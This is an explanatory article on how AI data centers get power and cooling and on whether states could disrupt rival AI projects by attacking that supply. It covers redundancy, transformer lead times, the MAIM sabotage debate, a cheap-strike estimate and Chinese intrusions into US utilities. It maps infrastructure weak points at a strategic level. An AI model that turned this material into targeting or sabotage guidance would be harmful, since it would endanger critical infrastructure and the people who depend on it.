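# Attacks on electricity and cooling supply as a way to disrupt AI data centers

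## How a large AI data center gets its power and cooling

A large AI data center draws as much electricity as a city, and much of its power and cooling equipment stands outside the walls that protect the chips. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI work might find this equipment easier to attack than the computing cluster itself. There is no public case of anyone stopping an AI training cluster this way, so the evidence is indirect, and weighing it requires some knowledge of how a data center gets its electricity and removes heat.

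The largest AI data centers can use more power than the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest site in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of capacity for computing hardware alone. xAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. These site figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. To include cooling and electrical losses, Epoch AI multiplies them by about 1.2 for operators such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for most others, which puts the whole New Carlisle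 site near 1,240 MW at its peak. Traditional data centers typically stayed below 30 MW, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) by Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues.

The computing hardware sits in racks, which are steel cabinets full of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its power draw as 190 to 230 kilowatts (kW). Most existing facilities can take racks of only about 15 kW, according to *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025), the notes of a roundtable of data center operators. In *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a building plan from the server maker Supermicro, each 5 megawatts of power supports 1,152 GPUs, so a gigawatt campus built to that plan would hold about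 230,000.

### From the transmission line to the rack

A data center that needs more than 100 MW has to connect to the transmission grid, the high-voltage lines that carry bulk power over long distances, rather than to the local distribution network that supplies homes, offices and older data centers. The line ends at a substation, a site with transformers and switches that change voltage and route power. Large power transformers, which are custom-built and slow to replace, lower the voltage to a medium level, commonly between 12 and 35 kilovolts. Switchgear then divides the supply among cables that run to the separate halls.

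A smaller transformer near the racks lowers the voltage again, to 480 volts in the United States. The power then passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics that keeps equipment running through short outages, and through distribution units to the racks. Power supplies in the rack convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside the chip finally lower the voltage to less than one volt. Mughees and colleagues give losses of 2 to 3 percent for distribution on the campus, 2 to 4 percent for the UPS, 4 to 6 percent for the rack power supplies and 8 to 12 percent for the regulators. Combined, these losses mean that 15 to 23 percent of the power turns into heat before it reaches the processor cores.

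A large data center has many small power units near the racks but only a few large transformers near the grid. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) calculates how much equipment a generic site needs, to help grid planners. Its 100 MW design has 40 identical blocks, each with its own small transformer, standby generator and UPS. Four large transformer sets, including one spare, connect all the blocks to the high-voltage supply. At 500 MW, the site has 200 generators, and its power enters through a group of four even larger transformers, again including one spare. A failed generator therefore puts at risk one block in 40 at the smaller site or one in 200 at the larger, while a failure close to the grid can affect much more of the site at once.

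Data centers have two kinds of backup for grid outages of different lengths. The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) responds within about 20 milliseconds and carries the load for seconds or minutes. If the outage lasts longer, a generator, usually diesel, starts up and a transfer switch moves the load onto it. In traditional data centers, the generators can supply power for several hours. AI sites are changing this arrangement. Mohammadi and colleagues describe battery plants that could power a whole site for one to four hours, and Lee, Wojda and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*, describe battery units inside the racks that make a central UPS unnecessary. Some campuses also have their own power plants at or beside the data center. Many sites switch to backup at the first sign of a grid disturbance, so their ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a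 brief disturbance, affects the grid as much as the owner.

Ordinary AI training makes power demand swing sharply within seconds. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reported that these swings cause batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. Some backup equipment may therefore fail when an operator needs it, and a dead battery or broken pump is weak evidence of sabotage on its own.

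### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. Older halls blow chilled air past the servers. According to O'Neil's notes, air cooling can handle up to about 20 kW per rack, or about 40 kW with a heat exchanger in the rack door. Current AI racks give off far more heat than that, so the newest AI hardware depends on liquid cooling.

NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes how the company's Rubin machines are cooled. A cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid, sits directly on each processor. The coolant is three parts water to one part propylene glycol. It enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. Pumps circulate it in a closed loop between the servers and a coolant distribution unit, and from there the heat travels to equipment outdoors. Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kW per rack. If the coolant warms by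 ten degrees, removing that much heat takes nearly six liters of coolant per second through each rack.

The method an operator uses to release heat outdoors determines how much the site depends on a water supply. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water. Dry coolers are large radiators that use only outside air. Chillers are refrigeration machines, used when the weather or the facility's design means outside air alone is not cool enough. NVIDIA puts the water use of a conventional cooling-tower system at roughly 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would use about 7 million gallons a day. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) gives a somewhat lower figure, 5 million gallons a day, as the upper end for large facilities. Dry coolers in a favorable climate use almost no water, though NVIDIA acknowledges that some places might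 need chillers for about 1 percent of the year, and that cooling with outside air is harder in Phoenix than in the Scottish Highlands.

Some very large sites already use closed cooling loops. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater data center near Atlanta, where the cooling system is filled once, with as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and recirculates it without evaporation. A very large chiller plant removes the heat. An interruption in the municipal water supply would have little effect on this kind of system but could seriously disrupt one that uses evaporative towers.

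Both kinds of cooling need electricity, because pumps, fans and chillers all run on it. If the pumps have no backup power, a power failure also stops the cooling. A site that loses coolant flow has to shut down its racks, even if it still has full power.

### The computers that run the plant

Power engineers, who use the term IT differently from security specialists, call a data center's computing hardware its IT load and everything that supports that hardware non-IT load. In its 2026 alert *Essential Action to Industry*, NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, tells planners to model the IT load separately from non-IT load such as cooling motors. NERC also asks them to collect the settings of uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) and to model the controls that switch a site to and from backup power, because those settings determine how the site responds to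 a grid fault.

In security, IT means the systems that handle information, including office networks, servers and the cluster. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and chillers. An intruder in an IT system can steal or corrupt data, while an intruder in an OT system may be able to stop a machine and, in bad cases, break it. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, lists cooling, fire suppression, water pumping and power distribution among the control systems an AI data center depends on.

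These systems have different owners and regulators. The data center's operator usually controls the chillers and the UPS, the electric utility runs the grid upstream, and a city or a rural cooperative often runs the waterworks. A company can therefore guard its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, very well and still have no say over the security of a nearby substation.

### Redundancy

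Engineers write N for the amount of equipment a site needs to carry its full load. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1 Electrical* gives the example of a site that needs ten transformers, which would buy eleven under N+1 and twenty under 2N. The Uptime Institute (2021), an industry body, grades whole facilities in four tiers: basic capacity, redundant capacity, concurrently maintainable and fault tolerant. Large sites commonly aim for the third tier, which lets staff take any component out of service for repair while the site keeps running. To reach it, they generally use N+1 for transformers and generators and 2N for UPS and distribution, as *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) describes. Servers at these sites often have two power cords, each fed by a separate path.

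A spare gives less protection than the notation suggests if the rest of the path has none, so Challa and colleagues warn planners to judge redundancy from end to end. N+1 also relies on equipment failing one piece at a time, which is a reasonable assumption for worn parts and scheduled maintenance, but a deliberate attack, like a hurricane, can disable several pieces at once.

### Why some AI halls carry less backup

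Cloud data centers that run banking or hospital software need continuous power because customers notice an outage within seconds. AI training, by contrast, can be interrupted and resumed. In a training run, thousands of GPUs repeatedly adjust the internal numbers of a single model, working close to full power for several days to several months. The GPUs work in step and often wait for one another, so a fault in one part of the cluster can hold up the whole job. Developers periodically save a copy of the partly trained model to disk, called a checkpoint, so that they can restart from it. If the power fails, they lose the time of the outage and whatever the cluster computed since the last checkpoint.

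That makes outages more tolerable than they are for a bank, and backup equipment costs money and takes time to install. At its Atlanta site, Microsoft therefore chose to forgo on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution for the GPU fleet, after securing what it regards as a very reliable grid connection. It describes the result as "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning power for 99.99 percent of the time at the price of 99.9 percent. Over a year, 99.99 percent availability allows about 53 minutes without power, while 99.9 percent allows almost nine hours. The site does have energy storage, but Microsoft says its purpose is to smooth out power swings.

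The statement covers only the GPU fleet, so it is unclear how much backup the pumps, data storage and network have. Availability figures also reflect only ordinary faults and weather, so they can't be used to judge how reliable a grid connection would be under deliberate attack.

Meta made a similar choice for speed. In 2025 it was putting AI hardware into ultra-light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence Leadership Compute Talent and Data* describes the design as having no backup generation. The analysts thought Meta might have to shut down workloads on the hottest summer days. The Uptime Institute (2026) finds that some designers are considering batteries and software instead of generators, which would lower resilience but make construction faster and cheaper.

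Not all AI halls can easily tolerate a power cut. The operators in O'Neil's roundtable agreed that resilience matters more once a model is serving customers, and the same buildings often both train and serve models. They also pointed out that a site that must shut down for maintenance may face weeks of downtime or reduced capacity. Those operators came from finance, manufacturing, healthcare and rented data center space, so their views may not match those of a frontier AI company, which has far larger training runs and tighter deadlines.

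### Interruption and lasting damage

An attack on a data center's electricity or cooling supply can cause an interruption or lasting damage. An interruption ends when supply returns, and may last hours or days. For example, if a power line goes down, the halls lose power until the utility restores the line, and the developers then restart from the last checkpoint. Lasting damage means destroyed equipment, which somebody must repair or replace before the site can run normally again, so recovery takes as long as the slowest replacement part.

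That part is often a large transformer. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, lead times now exceed two years, and delivery schedules have stretched from under a year to more than four. The institute counts only two American plants that can make transformers as large as the most important data centers need. Challa and colleagues also report long waits for switchgear and standby generators. These waits are for new orders in a crowded market, and the institute's estimates draw largely on reports from 2023 and 2024. An owner with a spare on site, or a utility able to reroute power, could recover much sooner.

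The method of attack does not determine the result. A cyberattack may only switch equipment off, or it may wreck it. A bomb may destroy a transformer but barely interrupt the cluster if a spare takes over the load. An interruption can also damage the chips themselves if cooling fails while the hardware is still hot. The American Security Project warns that loss of cooling can destroy hardware.

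## The argument that the supply is easier to attack than the cluster

To corrupt a training run from the inside, an attacker has to break into a company's network or recruit an employee, then go unnoticed by engineers who watch the run closely. Cutting off the electricity or cooling requires no access to the model, the code or the chips. The large transformers outside the fence are few and slow to replace, and some sites have little backup for their GPUs.

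The sites also cannot be moved or hidden. Vogt and Kollars, in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (2026), point out that the new megacampuses concentrate great economic and military value in "a handful of fixed sites". One proposed campus in rural Utah would have its own gas pipeline feeding a nine-gigawatt power station. Krejsa, in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, treats the safety of the power grid and of American AI progress as a single problem, and hopes modern energy technology can protect both from attack.

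Besides easy access, however, a state would need the stoppage to last long enough to change the course of a race between AI developers, and the state would have to be able to tolerate the response. Most of the disagreement is about the last two conditions.

### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) started much of the public debate about sabotage between AI rivals. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it alone might dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it might destroy them by accident. The paper predicts that rivals, with reason to fear both outcomes, would sabotage such a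 project before it succeeded. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that MAIM already describes the great powers' position.

The paper arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from mildest to most severe. The first step is espionage. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers secretly tamper with a model or its training so that the result disappoints. If that fails, a state may turn to overt cyberattacks, including attacks on a data center's cooling systems or on nearby power plants. The next step is physical strikes on data centers, and the last is broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

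The ladder ranks attacks by how provocative they are, not by how hard they are to carry out. Its order suggests that a state would try to tamper with the cluster before attacking the power supply, because tampering is quieter. The ladder therefore supports the view that power and cooling are plausible targets, but not that they are easier to attack than the cluster.

Hendrycks and colleagues call physical strikes "likely unnecessary" because they expect cyberattacks to be enough. They advise states to improve their ability to disable AI projects with cyberattacks, so that those states never have to consider missiles. The methods they list include poisoning training data, corrupting model weights, interfering with the software that handles faulty GPUs, and attacking cooling or power.

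In describing the ladder, the paper says that attacks on cooling and power would disrupt a project directly, "if visibly", but its later list puts the same attacks among methods of which some leave "few overt signs" of intrusion and cause little diplomatic trouble. The two passages are consistent if "some" excludes cooling and power, or if the effect is visible but the cause is not. Engineers would notice at once that the pumps had stopped, but they might take weeks to learn why, since such equipment also fails on its own. An attacker who wants to make sabotage look like ordinary equipment failure has to keep it small and infrequent, however, because a campus that lost power five times in a month would soon have investigators on site.

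A small team that damages a substation in peacetime also fits poorly on this ladder, since it is neither a cyberattack nor a missile strike on a data center. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, fills part of the gap by ranking China's options against the United States. Deniable sabotage, such as paying local criminals to damage a site's link to the grid, is second from the bottom, just above cyberattacks. Missile strikes on the grid are two steps higher, and Delaney thinks China is much less likely to go that far. On this ranking, an attack on the same power supply could be mild or very severe.

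### Gladstone AI's visit to a data center

The best-known estimate of what such an attack would cost comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. In November 2024, they and a group of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals toured a data center that housed AI clusters for one of the largest cloud companies. One of the operators, who had firsthand experience of similar operations, estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. When the visitors asked the site's security lead how long it would take to get back online afterward, the lead replied, "A year? Six months at least."

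The brothers conclude from these two answers that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. If they are right, most states and even most criminal groups could afford such an attack.

However, the only evidence for it is one operator's judgment and one manager's spoken reply, both about a single building and neither based on a test. The published version blacks out the component, the method and the rest of the security lead's answer, so outsiders can't tell whether the component belonged to the power supply, the cooling system or something else, or whether the six-month figure accounted for spare parts and temporary repairs. The operator also assumed that the attacker already had the necessary parts, so the price may leave out much of the cost of an operation on foreign soil.

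Harris and Harris describe the weakness as easily fixed. According to one operator, simple and cheap additions would block the lowest-cost variants of the attack. If data center owners have made those additions since 2024, the cheapest attack no longer works and the $20,000 figure is out of date. But the visitors found other weaknesses, and Harris and Harris report that many critical components are highly exposed even in the most secure buildings and that replacements have waiting lists of several years. They concede that special government powers could shorten the wait considerably.

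The effect of an attack also depends on the size of the site. A $2 billion data center is small compared with some current projects, such as the $16 billion campus in Michigan that the Modern War Institute mentions. Losing one component might disable a single building, but only a fraction of a campus with many buildings and several large transformers. Edouard Harris nevertheless told *Time* that even the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate, are probably vulnerable to the same attacks.

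In the same article, Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the brothers also said they had learned of an attack on a specific component of an American AI data center. They said it would have taken the whole facility offline for months if it had succeeded, but did not name the site, date, component or attacker. If the account is accurate, somebody has already tried this kind of sabotage, but the account is second-hand and outsiders cannot check it.

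Harris and Harris also make an argument about repair, which relies less on anonymous testimony. Chinese factories make many of the transformers, generators and other parts that American data centers use. The brothers expect that in a race, China would quietly send those parts to its own projects first, and American buyers would see only longer delays. A state that damaged a rival's equipment might therefore also be able to slow its replacement. This would matter most for a site without its own spares, and it would give China an advantage that Russia, for example, does not have.

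They have weaker support for their claims that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage, and that such electronics are "known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers. For the second claim, they cite a news story from the broadcaster CBN, which is much weaker evidence than a published technical examination.

People in the industry seem more worried about physical attack than they used to be. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. The survey measures concern, though, and the think tank's definition of a physical attack includes theft and espionage as well as damage.

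### Scenarios of an AI race

Writers who imagine how a race to superintelligence might go often include sabotage. They say much less about electricity and cooling.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is the most widely read of these. In it, China gathers much of its AI computing power in one data center next to a nuclear power plant. After Chinese agents steal an American model, the US president authorizes cyberattacks on the Chinese project. The attacks do little immediate damage because the site has cut its connections to outside networks. The plot does not depend on an attack on the site's electricity supply, though that might look like the obvious next step, since the site still needs power.

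In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that if the United States were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something dramatic. Alexander tentatively gives strikes on American data centers as an example. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that attacks on data centers and chip factories would become likely if leaders came to see AI as a matter of national security while already fighting a conventional war over Taiwan.

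Harris and Harris describe a quieter scenario, which they say national security professionals consider very possible. An American company comes close to superintelligence, and China steals what it needs to reproduce the work. China then deniably sabotages the company's further progress while its own firms complete the work. The sabotage only has to delay the company until those firms catch up, and a series of unexplained power or cooling failures would suit that purpose well.

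The idea has also reached mainstream think tanks, with the United States as the attacker. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, in Washington, published Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI*. The report considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, could affect competition with China, and it raises the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centers to keep China from developing AGI first. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), records wide criticism of the suggestion as reckless.

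These works show that informed people on the American side find it conceivable that a state would attack a rival's AI infrastructure, and that some of them would consider doing it. They are poor evidence about how a state would attack, since most name the data center itself as the target and do not compare it with a substation or a pumping station.

### Delay and defeat

Critics of MAIM doubt that sabotage of any kind would stop an AI project. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, argues that sabotage would mostly cause delay because developers can restart from a checkpoint. Malicious software that destroys hardware rarely reaches all of it. Even Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines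 it could have hit. AI hardware is spread among different operators and differs in design, and staff who noticed an attack could turn off the power to stop it from spreading.

This objection has less force against an attack on the supply. A saboteur who wants to ruin hundreds of thousands of GPUs one by one has to reach them all, whereas a single transmission line or group of transformers may serve the whole cluster. But a power cut alone only interrupts operations. To cause a long delay, the attacker has to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, at a site without a spare.

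Even then, a company can move its training to another facility, and owners can rebuild destroyed data centers, as Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025). They also expect that spreading training over many sites or putting computing halls underground could make projects harder to disrupt. The United States already has very large campuses in several states, serving rival companies. An attack on one could cripple a particular developer, but to slow American AI as a whole, an attacker would have to hit several grid connections at about the same time. That would take far more people and preparation than the $20,000 operation at a single building.

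Abecassis has also watched two tabletop exercises, one based on *AI 2027*. The teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is small. Results like these depend heavily on what the organizers assume about repair times, so they are closer to structured expert opinion than to experimental evidence.

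Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, that a state threatened with sabotage of its AI program might as well continue and hope to avoid it, because giving in would also mean losing the program. The case for continuing is even stronger if sabotage would delay the program by only a few months.

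Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the policy can be useful without stopping superintelligence. They want to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on ways to check on one another. A government that expects sabotage has to put money and effort into protection, which leaves less for research. They also think current projects are easy to harm because the hardware costs billions of dollars, the buildings are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and companies that stopped to fix every weakness would fall behind their competitors.

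How much a delay matters depends on how close the race is. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. With a gap of that size, a six-month stoppage at a leading developer's main site could change who is ahead, while a two-day outage would hardly matter. A short outage might matter more once AI systems carry out AI research by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that this process would take months to years to produce superintelligence, while Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that it would take days or weeks. If it took days or weeks, even a short loss of power would set a developer back a great deal, but a rival would have very little time to notice what was happening and act.

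In a later review, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are personal estimates that cover every form of sabotage, so the share attributable to attacks on electricity and cooling is smaller and unknown.

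### Knowing when to strike

Satellites can photograph a campus, its cooling plant and the lines that feed it, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. Jason Ross Arnold raises this problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which argues that states will find it harder to follow a rival's progress than MAIM requires. A state could know exactly which substation serves a site without knowing whether the site is training a dangerous new system or answering customers' questions.

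Rehman and colleagues worry that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early. Wildeford and Delaney add that there may never be a clear moment to act, because AI improves in small steps and a country can keep advancing without crossing an obvious line. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad information makes conflict more likely, but regard this as a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their policy. They propose the start of fully automated AI research as a usable line, and argue that threats can work even when their exact limits are vague.

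An attacker who needs to disrupt the supply within weeks has to prepare beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that governments are doing so, because military cyber commands prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. The Chinese intrusions found in American utilities are at least consistent with that assumption. But an intruder with access to a utility's network still needs other information to decide when to use it.

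Another difficulty is that the victim may not know who attacked it, which Wildeford and Delaney list among the weaknesses of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who was responsible. That is plausible for a state that already expects to be attacked. It is less convincing when they describe early sabotage as a message that a rival has gone too far, because a victim who blames a faulty pump won't know it has been warned. A covert attack on cooling could slow a project down, but it is hard to see how it could also serve as a warning, as an acknowledged attack could.

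### Retaliation

Cutting off a data center's electricity may be technically easier than corrupting its models, but more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering an attack on American power plants would have to take that into account, and might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. A missile strike would be worse because, in Delaney's assessment, American commanders who saw a long-range Chinese missile approaching could not be sure that its warhead was conventional.

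Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same nuclear threat as proof that a vague threat can deter. They note that American generals have never said precisely which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has yet taken down the US grid with such an attack. But if they are right, this is also a reason to doubt that a rival would attack an AI data center's power supply, because the threat protects some of the equipment that their ladder lists as a target.

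A substation that serves only a data center is a narrower target than a power plant that also supplies homes and hospitals, and a government could more easily treat an attack on it as a limited act. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centers in remote places, so that an attack would endanger fewer civilians. Remote sites could also make an attack on the supply more tempting, since the attacker would have less reason to fear a public demand for revenge.

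Wildeford and Delaney also observe that governments regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centers as far beyond acceptable behavior. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, as they did for nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in 2026 suggest that war can change norms quickly, and a War on the Rocks commentary concluded that distance alone no longer keeps any data center safe. But those strikes took place in an open conflict, so they are weak evidence of what China or the United States would risk against the other in peacetime.

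The two sides draw opposite conclusions about whether to protect the supply. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain vulnerable to each other, and they warn against hardening that a rival could read as a drastic escalation. On this view, a company that buried its cables and bought spare transformers would weaken a useful restraint. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its AI projects and promises massive retaliation for any attack on them, though they call it risky. Harris and Harris would at least raise security until an attacker had to leave enough evidence to be identified, which would make a threat of retaliation credible.

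RAND researchers have since argued for resilience without the threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons and make its AI industry better able to absorb disruption, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. If a site could replace a damaged transformer in days, a rival would gain little by destroying one and would still risk retaliation.

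## Chinese intrusions found in American utilities

Since 2023, investigators have reported Chinese hackers inside the networks of American power and water companies, and the US government believes they are there to prepare for a crisis. Security specialists call this pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a network in peacetime to disrupt it later. Most of the reports concern Volt Typhoon, the Western name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into many US infrastructure networks.

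In the cases investigators have described in detail, the hackers explored networks and copied files but did not switch anything off, so there is only indirect evidence that they intend to.

### From communications to power and water

Microsoft disclosed Volt Typhoon's activity in May 2023. The group had been active since mid-2021, and its victims, in Guam and elsewhere in the United States, included utilities as well as communications, transport and manufacturing companies. Microsoft saw the hackers steal passwords and explore their victims' networks. It concluded with "moderate confidence" that they were developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Microsoft drew no such conclusion about electricity, and it described the group as one that typically gathers intelligence.

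Nine months later the US government went further in *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued this advisory with agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps American companies and public bodies defend their networks, and the NSA is the US electronic intelligence agency.

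The American agencies confirmed that Volt Typhoon had entered the IT networks of multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some of those networks, they saw signs that the hackers had kept access for at least five years. Some victims were small organizations with weak defenses that provided critical services to larger organizations or important places.

The agencies confirmed much less about the operational technology (OT) that runs physical equipment. In one case the hackers moved from the IT network to a control system and were in a position to reach a second one. At a water utility, they spent nine months moving through the network and reached a server next to the control systems. The server held saved connection details for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. These might have let the hackers into those systems, but the agencies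 do not report that they got in.

In another case, the hackers collected diagrams and documents about control systems, switchgear and relays (devices that detect faults and signal circuit breakers to open). They probably copied these files out of the network. The files alone would not let an attacker control a breaker, but an attacker who later gained control would need that kind of information to use it well.

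### Ten months in Littleton

The most detailed public case involves a small utility, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serves two towns about 30 miles northwest of Boston. On a Friday shortly before Thanksgiving 2023, the FBI called to warn the utility that Volt Typhoon was in its network. The caller said Littleton was one of about 200 infrastructure organizations the group had hit. Nick Lawler, the general manager, thought the call was a scam, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. He believed it only after federal agents arrived on Monday and the activity logs showed what the intruders had been doing.

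Lawler had reason to be surprised, because Littleton has no power plants of its own and is not part of the bulk electric system, the network of large plants and high-voltage lines. The hackers had been in the utility's systems since February 2023, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*.

Littleton worked with Dragos, an OT security company that tracks a group called Voltzite, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon. Dragos confirmed that the hackers had moved between machines in the network and had been active "close to the utility's OT". Its case study does not report that they entered the OT itself. A Dragos expert told The Record that the hackers were seeking operating procedures and data on the physical layout of the grid. They took no sensitive customer data, and Boston 25 News reported that the utility's operations continued normally.

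There is good evidence that hackers spent months in a small utility's network and looked for information about its physical equipment. Dragos has a reason to make the threat sound serious, because its case study also advertises its products, but the FBI found the intrusion and Lawler's account agrees with Dragos's on the main points. It is less clear why the hackers chose Littleton. They may have valued something it supplied, or they may have entered every poorly defended utility they could find.

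### Dragos's findings on 2025

Dragos (2026) reports that in 2025 Voltzite, a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon, reached engineering workstations, which staff use to set up and adjust control equipment. It copied configuration files and alarm data and looked into which conditions would make an operation stop. The group would have little reason to study shutdowns if it wanted only access to office networks.

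Dragos responded by moving Voltzite to the second stage of a standard model of attacks on industrial systems. In the first stage, an attacker breaks in and learns about the target. In the second, the attacker develops and carries out an attack on the physical process. Dragos moved Voltzite because it judged that the group has shown it can work with OT directly. The move does not mean that Voltzite has attacked a physical process.

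Dragos's accounts differ on where this happened. Its press release describes intruders who entered American pipeline operations and then reached the workstations. *2026 Electric OT Threat Trends and Defensive Priorities* (Tonkin, 2026), a Dragos briefing for power companies, places the same activity at electric organizations. If the victim was a pipeline company, the case shows what the group can do with industrial computers but is weaker evidence of its access to the grid. A pipeline intrusion could still matter to an AI campus that burns gas in its own power plant.

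Dragos found a second group, Sylvanite, while responding to incidents at US electric and water utilities. Sylvanite breaks in and then hands the access to Voltzite. At one electric utility, the handover took only days. Tonkin warns that such cooperation shortens the time between a first break-in and an intrusion that could affect OT, which used to be weeks.

Both groups also sought maps of utilities' equipment. According to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Dragos linked them to break-ins that exposed this geographic data, which it considers good enough to plan precise attacks on power and water supply. Researchers found that the hackers obtained operating and mapping data, but the sabotage motive is an inference, because the same data would interest a spy trying to understand how the American grid works.

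### How the agencies infer intent

CISA, NSA and FBI have "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon is preparing to move from IT networks into OT and disrupt it. They base this on the hackers' choice of targets and their behavior after breaking in. Spies normally keep collecting information once they have access, but after gaining powerful accounts, Volt Typhoon did very little except look around and make sure its stolen passwords still worked. It returned to the same organizations over several years, and probably took one victim's central password database three times in four years. Much of the information it did collect would help somebody cause physical effects.

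This reasoning is persuasive evidence that the hackers valued lasting access, since few spies would spend years renewing passwords for a water company they had finished studying. It is weaker evidence that China has decided to use that access. Armed forces prepare many options that their governments never choose, and the hackers' behavior is also consistent with a plan that Chinese leaders would approve only in a major war. Outsiders also have to trust the agencies' descriptions, since the records of their investigations are mostly secret.

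China denies any involvement. Its officials have usually blamed a criminal group or criticized the United States, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. According to the same report, Chinese officials at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva linked years of intrusions at ports, water utilities, airports and other American targets to US support for Taiwan.

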